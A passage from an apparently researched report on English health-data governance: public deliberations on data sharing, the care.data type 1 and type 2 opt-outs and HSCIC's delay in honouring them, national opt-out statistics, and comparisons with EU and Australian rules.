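In the third and most detailed national round, NHS England's *Cohort 3* (2025), 77% of the core group would have removed the opt-out for planning and improving NHS services, which they saw as part of a "social contract" with a service that is free to use. They wanted to keep the opt-out for research, where they were less sure who would use the data and why. Around a quarter saw a strong argument for having no opt-out at all. People in every strand wanted the option of more detailed choices, alongside a single choice for anyone who preferred it. In the fourth round, most participants wanted a further opt-out for linking health records to other kinds of data.

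These results suggest that people want different choices for different uses, though participants noticed that planning and research are hard to tell apart. The results also obscure a serious disagreement, since many transgender people, sex workers and survivors of domestic abuse in the third round insisted on an opt-out however secure the system was. They feared that someone would use the data against them.

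Commercial use was less of a fixed objection than the care.data row might suggest. The Manchester jurors answered the same questions about access before and after the three days:

| Who would get access | Jurors in favour before (of 34) | Jurors in favour after |
|---|---|---|
| NHS staff deciding which services to fund | 17 | 32 |
| University researchers studying prescribing | 23 | 29 |
| A drug company considering research on a genetic disease | 12 | 22 |
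| A private company comparing hospitals' deaths after surgery | 6 | 16 |
| An insurance company setting premiums | 2 | 4 |

Both companies that would make something useful to patients gained ten votes. The insurer stayed in last place, and the London summit also wanted to bar insurance companies completely.

Participants also wanted a return for the NHS. The Londoners asked for a share of profits and intellectual property, with charges that rose with a company's turnover. Participants in the first national round supported charging researchers enough to make a surplus, as long as the NHS kept it, and did not see this as selling their data. But about one in three people surveyed for that round thought it was wrong for the NHS to make money this way, according to NHS England's *National engagement on data* (2025).

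The review *Giving something back*, by Stockdale, Cassell and Ford (2019), found a similar pattern in earlier research. From more than 13,000 papers and reports, they selected 20 studies of public views in the UK and Ireland, including one that analysed 3,537 tweets about care.data. People were widely willing to share records for the common good, but very rarely without conditions. They asked whether the organisation that wanted the data could keep them secure, and what it wanted them for. Concern about purpose may explain why the insurer did so badly in Manchester, since jurors had no particular reason to think insurers were worse than drug companies at keeping data safe.

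The government has been slow to act on the national recommendations. The third report came out in October 2025, and the health department was still considering it when NHS England's *Cohort 4 report* appeared in 2026. repetition.me's *Have your say on government e-petitions* reproduces a reply to a petition in which the government promised that the 2025 recommendations "will shape changes" to the national data opt-out. The NHS's official *National data opt-out* page lists no plans to develop the service further.

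The government may move faster on GP records. In the second round, whose report is also titled *National engagement on data* (2025), the core group overwhelmingly wanted national or regional bodies to decide on secondary uses, to take the burden off individual practices. They also wanted those bodies to have some independence from political control. If Ali is right that the current proposal passes control from clinicians to politicians, ministers would be moving decisions away from practices, as participants wanted, but without the independence they also asked for.

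### Shared datasets for AI

None of these exercises was mainly about training AI models. The closest test case is the National Data Library, the British government's plan to make public-sector data easier to use. *National Data Library* (2026), a progress update from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), puts its funding at over £100 million and lists AI development among its purposes.

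Labour had promised the National Data Library in its election manifesto, so the public could influence its design but not whether it should exist. *National Data Library* (Tennison, 2024) describes an invitation-only workshop that the campaign group Connected by Data held in December 2024 on how the public and civil society could help to govern the library. DSIT then commissioned ten online focus groups and ten interviews, which took place in February and March 2025, early enough to influence the design. Participants asked for ongoing consultation and clear information on who could use which data and why. But DSIT's *National Data Library Report* (2026) records their first impressions of an idea they had only just heard about, so it is closer to an opinion survey than to a citizens' jury. The report came out in April 2026, more than a year after the interviews.

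The Health Data Research Service, a joint project of the government and the medical charity Wellcome, will give researchers a single point of access to existing health datasets. When officials presented it to the NHS's public panel in August 2025, members asked for involvement, not just engagement, because decisions on governance and structure were already under way, according to NHS England's *Health and Social Care Data Public Panel minutes and action notes* (2025). By the October meeting, the government had decided that the service would be a government-owned company accountable to ministers, and was recruiting a chief executive. The panel thought public involvement should not wait for that appointment, according to the October minutes (NHS England, 2025).

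The rules on patients' choices could still change. In *HDRS could be good* (2026), the campaign group medConfidential asks the service to commit to leaving out the data of anyone who has opted out of research. Researchers and ministers both want the service, so it will probably go ahead whatever the public says, and public involvement can make the most difference to commitments like this one.

Public consultation on AI itself is at an earlier stage. DARE UK, a programme that develops secure systems for research on sensitive data, ran a small pilot dialogue about AI trained on such data. Its report, *A pilot public dialogue exploring views towards the development and use* (2026), says the conversation kept drifting to ChatGPT and other internet-based AI. This makes it harder to get informed opinions on AI and pooled records, because participants arrive with a different kind of AI in mind.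 *Let's talk AI* (Waind, Porter and Kashef, 2026) reports that existing safeguards reassured people about their privacy but did not remove their fear that someone would misuse the data or the AI. Participants wanted AI to remain a tool and not to make decisions. Both projects were meant to inform larger UK-wide discussions.

In 2023 Anthropic, working with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot's behaviour. No AI developer seems to have held a comparable exercise on whose data should go into the training set, a choice the developer has already made by the time a model is ready for people to try.

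### Objections to public engagement

**Panels are small and unusual.** The four national rounds had about 420 people in their core groups, out of a population of some 57 million. Small groups can also differ by chance. The two Manchester juries heard identical evidence, but one was unanimous on whether the NHS body should create the records at all, and the other split 13 to 4. Ten jurors in the first jury would have given access to local authorities planning care homes, compared with six in the second.

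Even when participants are recruited well, they spend days on the subject, so their opinions may differ from those of the public the policy applies to. In the second national round, survey respondents were more reluctant than the core group to take decisions away from GPs. A government that acts on the core group's advice may therefore still meet public opposition. OneLondon acknowledged that its summit was not an opinion poll and that the recommendations still had to be explained to other Londoners and tested.

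**Engagement can legitimise a decision that someone has already made.** One Manchester juror came to suspect that the jury was there to make data linkage look legitimate. The organisers choose the question and the witnesses, and people tend to favour research more after hearing about its benefits. The third national round recommended a narrower opt-out, which suited the bodies that funded the round.

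Organisers can make this harder to do. In Manchester, "No" was an option on the ballot, an independent panel reviewed the materials, and a leading critic of care.data gave evidence. The London summit's oversight group included Phil Booth, also of medConfidential. Information did not change everyone's views in the same direction either. In a 2025 study of three community juries, *Societal views on using risk-based innovations to inform cancer screening*, 14 of 24 participants became more sure about using data from outside healthcare and 5 became less sure. In its report on the first national round, NHS England warns readers not to treat the results as "blanket permission" to use health data.

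The objection is strongest when nothing important is left to decide. The best protection is to publish, before the first session, which parts of the plan can still change and who will reply to the recommendations.

**Consultation costs money and takes time.** Planning the Manchester question took nine months, and the London summit finished about seven months after OneLondon commissioned it. Tully and colleagues accept that juries are too expensive to use for every policy, and recommend them for important topics that are hard to resolve. For a national database, the cost looks modest beside the £7.7 million that NHS England spent on care.data.

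**There is no obvious public to consult about worldwide data.** Manchester's organisers could use the census to build a jury, and London's had a list of boroughs. A company that trains a model on text from the internet has no equivalent. Its dataset includes people in many countries, some of whom never posted anything but appear in what others wrote. They do not share a government or a health service that could act on their recommendations.

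This doesn't seem to me a good enough reason to ask nobody. A developer could still hold juries in several countries, or start with the groups most exposed to harm. The results would show which uses people object to and why, but they would not be consent from everyone whose data is included, and a jury in one country could hardly speak for people in another.

### Evidence on opt-out rates

No published study seems to show that public engagement lowers opt-out rates or saves a data scheme from collapse. Most of the evidence concerns what participants say at the end of a session. For example, Healthwatch Bedford Borough, reporting on six workshops in the East of England in 2024, concluded from what attendees said that few people would opt out of a secure data environment, another name for a trusted research environment. *Blueprint for Co-production*, a case study of one standing panel, reports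 that evidence on such panels is also thin.

The London framework went ahead after its summit, but one success is not enough to establish that the summit was the reason. Managers willing to listen to 100 members of the public may also be more careful in other ways. A better test would compare the number of opt-outs in regions that held deliberations at different times.

National opt-out figures are not reassuring. The 2021 scheme raised the share of people with a national data opt-out from below 1% to above 5%. In August 2026, after all four rounds of national engagement, the health minister James Frith told MPs that about 60,000 more people had opted out in four months (The Next Web, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, 2026). That is only about 0.1% of the population. Frith attributed the rise to media interest in the Federated Data Platform, an NHS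 system for joining up data, and worried about mistrust of its supplier, the American company Palantir.

We cannot tell from these numbers whether opt-outs would have risen further without the engagement programme. Few of the people who opted out can have taken part in it. The choice of supplier was also not among its four topics, so the rise is weak evidence about how engagement works on the questions it did cover.

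## The two care.data opt-outs, step by step

An opt-out rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the opt-out did. care.data had two opt-outs, both for secondary uses of patient data such as research. Neither was meant to affect a patient's own treatment. A type 1 opt-out kept identifiable data inside the GP practice. A type 2 opt-out let the data go to HSCIC but stopped HSCIC from passing them on in identifiable form.

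The NHS had a separate opt-out that did affect care, for the Summary Care Record, which gives staff who treat a patient elsewhere a few basic facts, such as medicines and allergies. RCGP's *Type 1 objections and the National Data Opt-Out* lists this record separately because a type 1 objection has no effect on it. Vezyridis and Timmons, in *Dissenting from care.data*, analysed 100 different opt-out forms from practices' websites, and 19 of them also let patients opt out of the Summary Care Record or a local sharing scheme. A patient who was annoyed about care.data could opt out of these too and affect their own treatment without meaning to.

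### From the GP practice to the data centre

For either opt-out, a patient told staff at the practice, often on a form that the practice had written itself, and someone entered a code in the patient's record. HSCIC's *Data Provision Notice Patient Objections Management* (2015), a legal notice to every practice in England, lists the codes. In one of the coding systems that GPs used, 9Nu0 recorded a type 1 objection and 9Nu4 a type 2. Two more codes recorded a change of mind. None of the 100 forms explained whether the patient would be told that the practice had entered the code.

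For type 1, the check took place at the practice. GPES, the extraction software, would find the code and skip that patient's record. The only information it would send HSCIC about objections was the practice's total, as Davies (2014), a director at HSCIC, explained in a letter to medConfidential. HSCIC would therefore not know who had objected.

This seems to have been a late correction. Phil Booth of medConfidential told the Health Committee in February 2014 that, until about a week earlier, information would still have left the records of people who had opted out. Nobody was harmed, because HSCIC had not extracted anything, but by then the NHS had spent weeks telling people they could object.

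Type 2 took more steps because HSCIC would hold the data and had to know whose records not to release. Each month GPES would collect the objector's NHS number, the objection code and the date of the entry. It would also collect any earlier changes of mind, so that HSCIC could apply the latest choice. Before releasing an identifiable dataset, HSCIC would search it for those NHS numbers and withhold the matching records.

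A patient could choose both opt-outs. Davies wrote that HSCIC would then still need the NHS number to apply the type 2 objection, so one identifiable item would have to leave the practice even if the patient wanted none to.

Neither opt-out kept hospital records away from HSCIC, because hospitals supplied those records and a code in the GP's system had no effect on them. Hospital Episode Statistics has no role in treatment. In a ministerial answer, Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, the government confirmed that the NHS keeps the dataset for secondary uses such as planning, payment and policy. No combination of the two opt-outs let patients limit the NHS to using their records only for care.

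### One patient under each choice

Suppose a GP records a diabetes code in a woman's notes, and she later spends a week in hospital with an infected foot. The table shows what happens to both pieces of information.

| Her choice | What leaves the GP practice | What HSCIC holds | Identifiable data that a researcher or company could receive | De-identified data that a researcher or company could receive |
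|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opt-out | The diabetes code, with her NHS number, date of birth, postcode and gender | The diabetes code joined to the hospital stay | Both facts, given a legal basis such as section 251 approval | Both facts, joined under a code that replaces her identity |
| Type 1 | Nothing about her, though she adds one to the practice's total of objections | The hospital stay | The hospital stay, given a legal basis | The hospital stay |
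| Type 2 | The same as with no opt-out, plus her objection and its date | The diabetes code joined to the hospital stay, plus her objection | Nothing, apart from a list of exceptions | Both facts, joined under a code that replaces her identity |
| Both | Her NHS number, her type 2 objection and its date, but no medical facts | The hospital stay, plus her type 2 objection | Nothing, apart from a list of exceptions | The hospital stay |

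The GP half of the table describes a plan that was never carried out. The last two columns cover the case where the programme had already opened the joined records to users beyond NHS commissioners. The type 2 rows follow the rules HSCIC applied from April 2016.

A type 1 opt-out matters a good deal to a study of diabetic foot infections, because the researcher would see a hospital patient with an infected foot but nothing from her GP's notes. A type 2 opt-out would not affect the study if the researcher used de-identified data, which made up most of the releases in HSCIC's 2013 register.

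### The dispute over de-identified hospital records

The last column would have surprised many of the people who opted out, because the release of hospital data was what had alarmed them. When HSCIC began to apply type 2 objections in spring 2016, medConfidential asked whether they would cover hospital records that carried a code in place of a name, and learned that they would not.

In a letter of May 2016, HSCIC (2016) conceded that replacing identifiers with codes was not enough alone to meet the Information Commissioner's code of practice on anonymisation. Its case rested on its review of every application and a contract with more safeguards than the code listed. In a second letter, in June, HSCIC (2016) argued that the law did not require anonymisation to be free of risk, only that someone controlled the risk. A recipient who re-identified patients without permission would break both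 the contract and data protection law. HSCIC also said that it released nothing for purely commercial purposes, as the Care Act 2014 required.

The campaigners took the matter to the Information Commissioner in July. The strongest part of medConfidential's *Complaint about objections to dissemination of data from the HSCIC* (2016) is about dates. Many releases kept the exact dates of treatment, and a mother's hospital record includes the dates she gave birth. Anyone who knows her children's birthdays could probably pick out her record, then use the code that replaces her name to find the rest of her hospital history. The complaint also cites Latanya Sweeney of Harvard, who matched newspaper reports to comparable American hospital data and re-identified 43% of the people reported as hospitalised.

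medConfidential added a simpler argument. Some risk might be acceptable for the population as a whole, but HSCIC could remove it entirely for the people who had asked it to.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) replied in November, in *Complaint about objections to dissemination of data from the HSCIC* (2016). It accepted that HSCIC's safeguards matched those in the code of practice. Whether a particular release was anonymous would depend on the data and on what else the recipient held, so the ICO expected regular reviews and tests of the methods. It had received no complaint that a recent release had exposed anyone. The reply left the policy in place without endorsing every release made under it, and did not address the argument about people who had already objected.

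medConfidential regarded the policy as a reduction in what patients had been promised. HSCIC's own account had changed less than that suggests, because Davies had written in February 2014 that type 2 covered identifiable data, and that HSCIC would use the NHS numbers to de-identify objectors' data before release. But many patients had signed something broader. Six of the forms that Vezyridis and Timmons collected told HSCIC not to disclose to third parties "any information they hold on me (from any NHS source)". People who signed that form had good reason to think their hospital records would stay put, whatever HSCIC had told a campaign group.

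### Two years without type 2

Until 29 April 2016 HSCIC applied no type 2 objections at all, even to identifiable data. It went on releasing hospital records throughout.

The objections were recorded in GPs' computer systems, and HSCIC expected to collect them through GPES. When NHS England halted care.data, nobody collected the objections, but releases of hospital data continued because they did not depend on care.data. HSCIC's leaders knew about this gap early. HSCIC's *Care Bill Amendments*, a paper for the April 2014 board meeting, warned that applying type 2 objections would take a significant amount of work.

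In November 2014 the care.data programme board decided to offer only type 1 opt-outs in the pilots and asked HSCIC to honour type 2 objections patients had already made. HSCIC then found two problems, which its chair, Kingsley Manning, described in written evidence to the parliamentary health committee.

One was the number of objections. GP software suppliers thought there might be "perhaps as many as 700,000" type 2 objections, though HSCIC had not yet verified this figure. According to Pulse, a magazine for GPs, Manning admitted that HSCIC lacked the resources and processes to handle so many.

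The other problem was the wording of the codes. The type 1 code, "Dissent from secondary use of general practitioner patient identifiable data", applies only to secondary use. The type 2 code, "Dissent from disclosure of personal confidential data" by HSCIC, has no such limit, so read literally it forbids HSCIC from sending out a patient's data even for that patient's own treatment. According to Pulse, HSCIC told MPs in January 2015 that, as the code stood, it could not share objectors' data for electronic prescriptions, bowel cancer screening, electronic referrals or pathology reports. By then, the national campaign had told patients that opting out would not affect their care.

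Caldicott told the committee that month that about 100 patients had already missed out on services. HSCIC replied that these patients had used a different form, which did not affect care, and that nobody had lost a service. The reply is convincing, because HSCIC could hardly have blocked anyone's screening invitation with objections it had not yet collected. Digital Health's *Delay to 700,000 patient opt-outs* (2015) shows that Manning made the same point in his evidence. Screening would have been at risk only if HSCIC had applied the code as written.

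Official statements in this period did little to clear up the confusion about the opt-outs. NHS England's *Important information on data sharing opt out* (2015) announced that the care.data opt-out was "not currently live" and would not affect direct care. A reader commented underneath that there were two opt-outs and asked whether they applied to care.data or to all data. On 21 January, Sam Smith of medConfidential told the Health Committee that NHS England had been working since the previous February on what the opt-out did and still had no answer (*Handling of NHS patient data*, 2015). According to medConfidential's *What actually happened with care.data*, the programme's senior owner told its advisory group that summer, falsely as it turned out, that somebody had vetoed the promise that opting out would not affect care.

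The wording cannot explain the first ten months of the delay, although Pulse gave it as the reason the NHS had ignored the objections. By Manning's account, HSCIC noticed the problem only after the programme board's request in November 2014. The Information Commissioner later referred to "legal and technological reasons", which fits the sequence better. HSCIC needed a formal direction to collect the objections, and for a long time it did not have one. In a board paper of May 2015, NHS England (2015) took the detailed rules on objections out of the care.data directions, because they reached beyond that programme, and left them to the Health Secretary. In October, through NHS Digital's *Patient objections Directions 2015*, he gave HSCIC the power to collect objections, and the first collection was due in December. The original mistake was to offer patients a choice before anyone had built the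 means to carry it out, though the wording made the problem harder to fix.

HSCIC seems to have been unable to act on the objections for most of that time, although The Conversation describes them as ones it could have applied at once but disregarded. The effect on patients was the same.

### The 2016 direction and undertaking

medConfidential complained to the Information Commissioner in June 2015. By November the ICO had found that HSCIC was in breach of the first principle of the Data Protection Act, which requires fair and lawful processing, according to Digital Health's *Patient opt-outs actioned by January* (2015). HSCIC expected to put things right by January 2016. It missed that date while it waited for the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, to settle what a type 2 objection meant.

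Hunt's direction is dated 14 April 2016, and Manning signed an undertaking to the Information Commissioner on 19 April. Both texts are in HSCIC's *Health and Social Care Information Centre Board* (2016), the papers for its May board meeting.

The direction supplied the missing purpose. A type 2 objection now meant that HSCIC should not release or publish a patient's confidential information for purposes beyond that patient's direct care, and national screening programmes counted as direct care. It did cover most of the identifiable data that researchers obtained under section 251. Hunt also listed the cases in which HSCIC could release identifiable data in spite of an objection:

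- The law required the release, or the patient had explicitly agreed to it.
- The data were for controlling infectious disease or for official statistics, or there was an overriding public interest.
- The data were going to the national cancer registry, to the register of congenital anomalies and rare diseases, or to NHS England under one named approval.
- HSCIC had no practical way to apply the objection. This covered the Cancer Waiting Times system, for example, and any record without a valid NHS number.

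Hunt told HSCIC to overcome the technical barriers as soon as it could and to analyse how removing objectors would change its datasets, since non-random gaps can distort research.

According to the undertaking, the Commissioner thought HSCIC had broken the law by sharing data unfairly. HSCIC could point to legitimate reasons for each release, but people who had opted out would reasonably expect their opt-out to work. The Commissioner also criticised HSCIC for doing nothing to inform the people affected beyond putting a statement on its website.

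HSCIC made seven commitments to avoid an enforcement notice. It would have a working system within six months and make sure the affected patients could find out what had happened. It would also contact organisations that had received the affected data since January 2014, tell them to stop passing the data on, and ask them, where possible, to delete their copies in exchange for a version without the objectors' records. A researcher who had already used the data in a study might not be able to return them.

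These commitments did less than they appeared to. As medConfidential pointed out, HSCIC's policy excluded de-identified hospital records from type 2 opt-outs, so on that reading HSCIC did not have to contact the organisations that held them.

Even the narrower task was slow. Digital Health's *Data breaches ongoing as NHS Digital pushes opt-outs* (2016) reported that in September HSCIC, by then called NHS Digital, was still chasing organisations that had not destroyed their data, and that some objections were still not being honoured. The ICO's auditors visited in December and found a small amount of work remaining. NHS Digital accepted their recommendations. Digital Health's *NHS Digital will not face “regulatory action” from ICO* (2017) reported that on 10 February 2017, three years after the leaflet, the ICO announced it would take no regulatory action at that stage.

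### The number of objectors

Once HSCIC could collect the objections, it found far more than it had expected. The first official count, published in April 2016, was 2.2% of more than 56 million patients, or roughly 1.2 million people (HSCIC, 2016). The Commissioner's undertaking, signed the same month, used the old estimate of 700,000, which is probably why the lower number still appears in accounts of care.data.

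The share was still 2.2% in HSCIC's *Care Information Choices, May 2016* (2016). The same release gives 1,461,877 type 1 codes in GP records, but the number of patients may be lower because someone who had been registered at two practices might be counted twice. HSCIC could not remove these duplicates because it received only totals under the type 1 design, with no names or NHS numbers to compare.

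The rate also varied widely by area. Digital Health reported that more than 13% of patients in Oldham had a type 2 objection, compared with 0.2% in some other areas. Differences in concern about privacy can hardly explain the whole gap, so what practices told their patients and how staff entered the codes must also have made a difference.

The forms support this suspicion. Vezyridis and Timmons found between 42 and 45 different wordings for each type of objection. Most forms (81) offered the two types separately, but 15 offered a single choice, so the objections some patients could make depended on their practice. Only 26 forms said that opting out would not affect the patient's care, and only 32 said that the patient could opt back in. Eight had patients agree to their data being used within the NHS but refuse to let HSCIC pass it to any other organisation "for any purpose", which, read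 literally, included treatment.

The sample shows that a type 2 code could stand for quite different wishes. Vezyridis and Timmons chose forms for their variety and threw out duplicates, so we can't tell from the sample how common each wording was among England's 8,000 or so practices.

### Purpose, testing and wording

An opt-out's code has to include its purpose, because computers process the code and not the leaflet that explains it. The description of the Type 1 code included "secondary use", and it raised no worries about screening. The Type 2 code left the purpose out until the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, restored it in a letter. Even when the purpose is well defined, its exceptions need to be settled in advance. Hunt's list of exceptions was mostly reasonable, but patients could not read it until two years after they had made their choice.

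A simple trial would have exposed the technical failure. The planners could have entered each code for a made-up patient, run a test release and looked for that patient in the output. Type 2 would have failed because the code never reached HSCIC. The trial would have needed to cover every dataset that the promise covered, including the hospital data that HSCIC was already releasing. It would also have needed to come before the first real release, because the only remedy afterwards is to ask each recipient to find and destroy its copy.

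Clear wording is harder, because it can make an opt-out look less worth having. An honest type 2 form would have included a sentence such as "Researchers and some companies may still receive your hospital records without your name". Some patients would have accepted that, and others would have demanded an opt-out that covered de-identified data too. NHS England would have had to decide whether to give them one. Vezyridis and Timmons recommend a standard form with well-designed information, which would at least have given everyone the same question. The national data opt-out replaced type 2 in 2018 and brought the choice into one place, but it too applies only to confidential patient information, so patients still need to know that it doesn't cover de-identified records.

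## Separating care from other uses

The type 1 and type 2 opt-outs each stopped data at a particular place, so patients had to know how records travelled through the NHS to understand them. In 2018 England replaced type 2 with a choice about purpose, which lets patients decide whether the NHS may use their confidential information for anything beyond their own care. In principle, the choice applies wherever the information is. This is easier to explain, but it works only if officials and patients agree on what counts as care.

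### Caldicott's 2016 model

Dame Fiona Caldicott's review of July 2016 proposed a new opt-out, set out in eight short statements addressed to patients. Patients would state a preference once and could change it later, and every organisation in health and social care would respect it. The opt-out would cover research and the running of health and care services. Caldicott left open whether patients should answer one question about both uses or a separate question about each.

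The opt-out did not cover direct care. Patients could still ask a doctor not to share particular information with others treating them, but the model gave them no general way to refuse such sharing. Doctors share information for care on the basis of implied consent. A patient who accepts a referral expects the consultant to read the GP's letter, but few expect a researcher to read it.

Under the eight statements, a patient who had opted out could still consent to a particular study. The opt-out would not apply where the law required disclosure, as in some fraud investigations, or where there was an overriding public interest, such as controlling Ebola. It would also not apply to anonymised information.

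Caldicott wanted criminal penalties for people who re-identify anonymised data. The Data Protection Act 2018 made it an offence to do so knowingly or recklessly without the data controller's consent. That may deter a careless analyst, but it did not give patients what medConfidential had asked for in its complaint, a way to refuse the release of coded hospital records.

### The national data opt-out

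The national data opt-out began on 25 May 2018, the day the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. It had a single question, and the public NHS page *Choose if data from your health records is shared* (2023) describes it as a choice about "research and planning". Other organisations had until 31 July 2022 to comply, according to the UK government's *Approval standards and guidelines upholding objections under the national data opt-out*.

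NHS Digital converted every type 2 objection into the new opt-out. It wrote to affected patients aged 13 or over but sent nothing to the other 55 million patients, according to medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time* (2026). The campaign group also complains that opting out became harder for families. Previously, one paper form could register both objections for a whole household, but from 2018 a family needed a paper form for type 1, an online process for each person over 13, and a separate postal form for younger children.

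The new system records each choice against the patient's NHS number on the Spine, the central system that connects NHS services. According to the NHS, the choice stays there after the patient dies. For example, a hospital with section 251 approval to send identifiable records to a cancer study submits the patients' NHS numbers to a checking service. The service returns the list without the patients who have opted out, and the hospital sends records only for the rest. When NHS Digital released data itself, it removed the full record of anyone who had opted out, including the NHS number. It told the recipient how many records and patients were missing, and barred any attempt to identify those patients.

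This fixed the worst fault of type 2, because any organisation can now check a patient's choice before it releases data. But the check works only on records that carry an NHS number, and only where the opt-out applies in the first place. The exceptions follow Caldicott's model:

- Consent: a patient who has opted out and later joins a study is in that study, because specific agreement overrides the general refusal.
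- Legal duty: the opt-out has no effect on a court order or on data that the law requires an organisation to hand over. This includes data that the Health Secretary formally directs NHS England to collect.
- Overriding public interest: an organisation can disclose information to prevent serious harm, for example, whatever the patient has chosen.
- Anonymised data: the opt-out does not cover data that meet the Information Commissioner's standard for anonymisation. With enough controls, these can include the records of individual patients under a code.

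That leaves the national opt-out covering mainly identifiable information that would otherwise go to researchers and planners under section 251. Some organisations apply it more widely than the rule requires. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a government service that supplies researchers with de-identified GP records, receives no new data on anyone who has either a type 1 or a national opt-out, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. That may be why *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) describes the opt-out as applying to most research and planning, including de-identified datasets. Patients can't tell from the form which datasets apply the opt-out more widely than required.

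### What became of type 1

The government had meant to retire the type 1 opt-out. A separate choice about where data could go would be redundant if every organisation respected one choice about how it was used, and Caldicott had suggested that the opt-out should eventually not stop all flows into the national data centre. In 2017 the government promised to honour existing type 1 objections until 2020. In July 2021 Jo Churchill wrote to GPs to drop the start date for the new GP data scheme. In the same letter she put off retiring type 1 for at least another year and promised to consult the doctors' bodies and the National Data Guardian first. Practices still record type 1 objections.

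A type 1 opt-out keeps the record in the practice, while the national opt-out lets it leave but removes it from some later releases. The NHS applied type 1 opt-outs, but not the national opt-out, to the dataset of GP records it collected for the pandemic. This difference mattered once researchers used the dataset to train an AI model called Foresight.

The difference between the two opt-outs would have mattered to far more people in 2021. A type 1 objection would have kept a patient's record out of that year's GP data scheme, but the national opt-out would not have, and it would have had little effect on later releases of de-identified data. National opt-outs roughly doubled, but type 1 objections rose by only about a quarter. medConfidential blames NHS England for publicising only the national opt-out.

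About 1.34 million people registered a national opt-out in June 2021 alone, while type 1 objections rose by only about 540,000 between 2016 and 2025. So at least 800,000 people, and probably more, registered only the national opt-out, which would not have stopped the collection they were presumably worried about.

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of type 1 opt-outs. According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, the NHS does not record the number centrally. medConfidential puts it at 2 million, or 3.3% of patients, based on NHS England's monitoring of GP contracts in March 2025. It also reports that fewer than ten practices account for a tenth of the total. This is probably because some practices ask every new patient about opting out, while NHS England's standard registration form omits the question.

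### Opt-out numbers since 2018

The figures for the national opt-out are better. The NHS counts the NHS numbers with an opt-out and divides by the number of patients registered with a GP, leaving dead patients out of both counts, according to its *National Data Opt-Out open data dashboard*. The table below combines NHS statistics, some as reported by Tazare and colleagues and by medConfidential.

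| Date | Opt-outs | Share of registered patients |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2016 (type 2) | 1.23 million | 2.2% |
| 1 July 2018 | 1,602,910 | about 2.7% |
| End of May 2021 | 1,683,420 | 2.77% |
| End of June 2021 | 3,023,282 | 4.97% |
| 1 November 2021 | about 3.3 million | 5.39% |
| November 2024 | 3,619,104 | 5.40% |
| March 2025 | 3.464 million | 5.6% |
| November 2025 | about 3.4 million | 5.36% |

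The drop after November 2024 is probably not real. If 3.62 million opt-outs were 5.40% of patients, England would have 67 million patients, several million more than are registered. Most likely, the count included people who had died, whose opt-outs stay on the Spine, while the percentage left them out. The 5.6% for March 2025 also looks slightly high for 3.464 million opt-outs, and medConfidential suspects rounding. Allowing for these discrepancies, the rate has hardly moved since the end of 2021.

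These figures contradict the health minister James Frith, whose August 2026 letter to MPs put the opt-out rate below 1% before the 2021 scheme, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*. The rate was already 2.2% in 2016, when type 2 objections were still in use, and 2.77% just before the rush of June 2021. Frith's figure might count only people who opted out after the new service opened, since the total grew by only about 80,000 between July 2018 and May 2021. But that would leave out the 1.6 million people whose type 2 objections became national opt-outs. With them included, the rate roughly doubled after the 2021 scheme, while Frith's figure would mean it rose more than fivefold.

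There is no published total for late 2026, but adding Frith's reported 60,000 recent opt-outs to the 2025 count gives roughly 3.5 million people, or about 5.5%. In his letter, he also mentioned an earlier rise of about 20,000 in 2023, when the government announced the Federated Data Platform.

Opt-out rates varied more by place than by anything else the statistics measure. At the end of June 2021 the rate was 11.35% in Oldham, which had also stood out under the type 2 opt-out, and 2.31% in Doncaster. Tazare and colleagues found no clear link with deprivation. Women opted out more than men (5.53% against 4.41%), and the rate rose most steeply among people in their forties, from 2.89% to 6.04%.

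It is harder to learn why people opt out, because about 20% of people in polls say they have opted out, roughly four times the real rate. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports that 64% of those who said they had opted out were confident in the NHS's protections, compared with 52% of everyone surveyed. It concludes that opting out reflects caution and a wish for control more than opposition. But most of those who said they had opted out probably never did, so the survey is weak evidence about people who have.

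### Separate choices in Europe and Australia

England has one national choice about secondary use and a few separate opt-outs from particular care records. The European Union and Australia each combine both kinds of choice in a single system.

The European Health Data Space, created by Regulation (EU) 2025/327, separates primary use of health data, which is roughly direct care, from secondary use. The regulation came into force on 26 March 2025. Most of its rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029, and two years later for some kinds of data, such as genetic data. It does not apply in England.

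For primary use, Article 8 lets patients restrict which health professionals can see all or part of their record. Under Article 10, each country may also let people opt out of electronic access to their data altogether, and may allow a doctor to override the opt-out to save a life. This opt-out might therefore exist in some member states but not others.

Article 71 gives people in every member state the right to opt out of secondary use at any time, without giving a reason, and to change their mind later. The opt-out also covers coded records where the person's data can still be identified in the dataset, because EU law treats those as personal data. medConfidential asked for this protection and did not get it. However, a project that already has a permit can keep using the data of someone who opts out afterwards. National law may also let public bodies use objectors' data for important public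 purposes if they cannot get what they need in another way.

Article 53 of the regulation permits training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including AI systems, as a secondary use under scientific research. A company therefore can't claim that training a diagnostic model counts as care just because the model may one day be used to treat patients. Article 54 prohibits using the data for marketing or to set insurance premiums.

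Australia's My Health Record is an online summary of a person's health information that doctors and hospitals can add to and read. It began in 2012 as an opt-in system with few users. The government then decided to create a record for everyone who did not opt out by a deadline, which it extended to 31 January 2019. About 2.5 million people opted out, almost 10% of those eligible. During the dispute over this change, Parliament amended the law so that cancelling a record would delete it. It also barred insurers and employers from using the data.

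People who keep their record can hide particular documents from particular providers. They can also press a button marked "Withdraw Participation", which excludes their data from research and public health uses while their doctors keep using the record. Under the government's 2018 framework, researchers may receive identifiable data only with the person's consent. The button therefore applies to de-identified data, which England's national opt-out generally does not cover. Research releases were to start in 2020 at the earliest but were delayed well past that, so there is little evidence of how the choice works in practice.

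Australia's 10% opt-out rate is not good evidence that people object to care records more than to research. Australians had a deadline and months of hostile news coverage, and most could opt out online in a few minutes. England's opt-out has no deadline, and opt-outs there rose sharply only once, when the 2021 scheme had a deadline.

### DeepMind and the Royal Free

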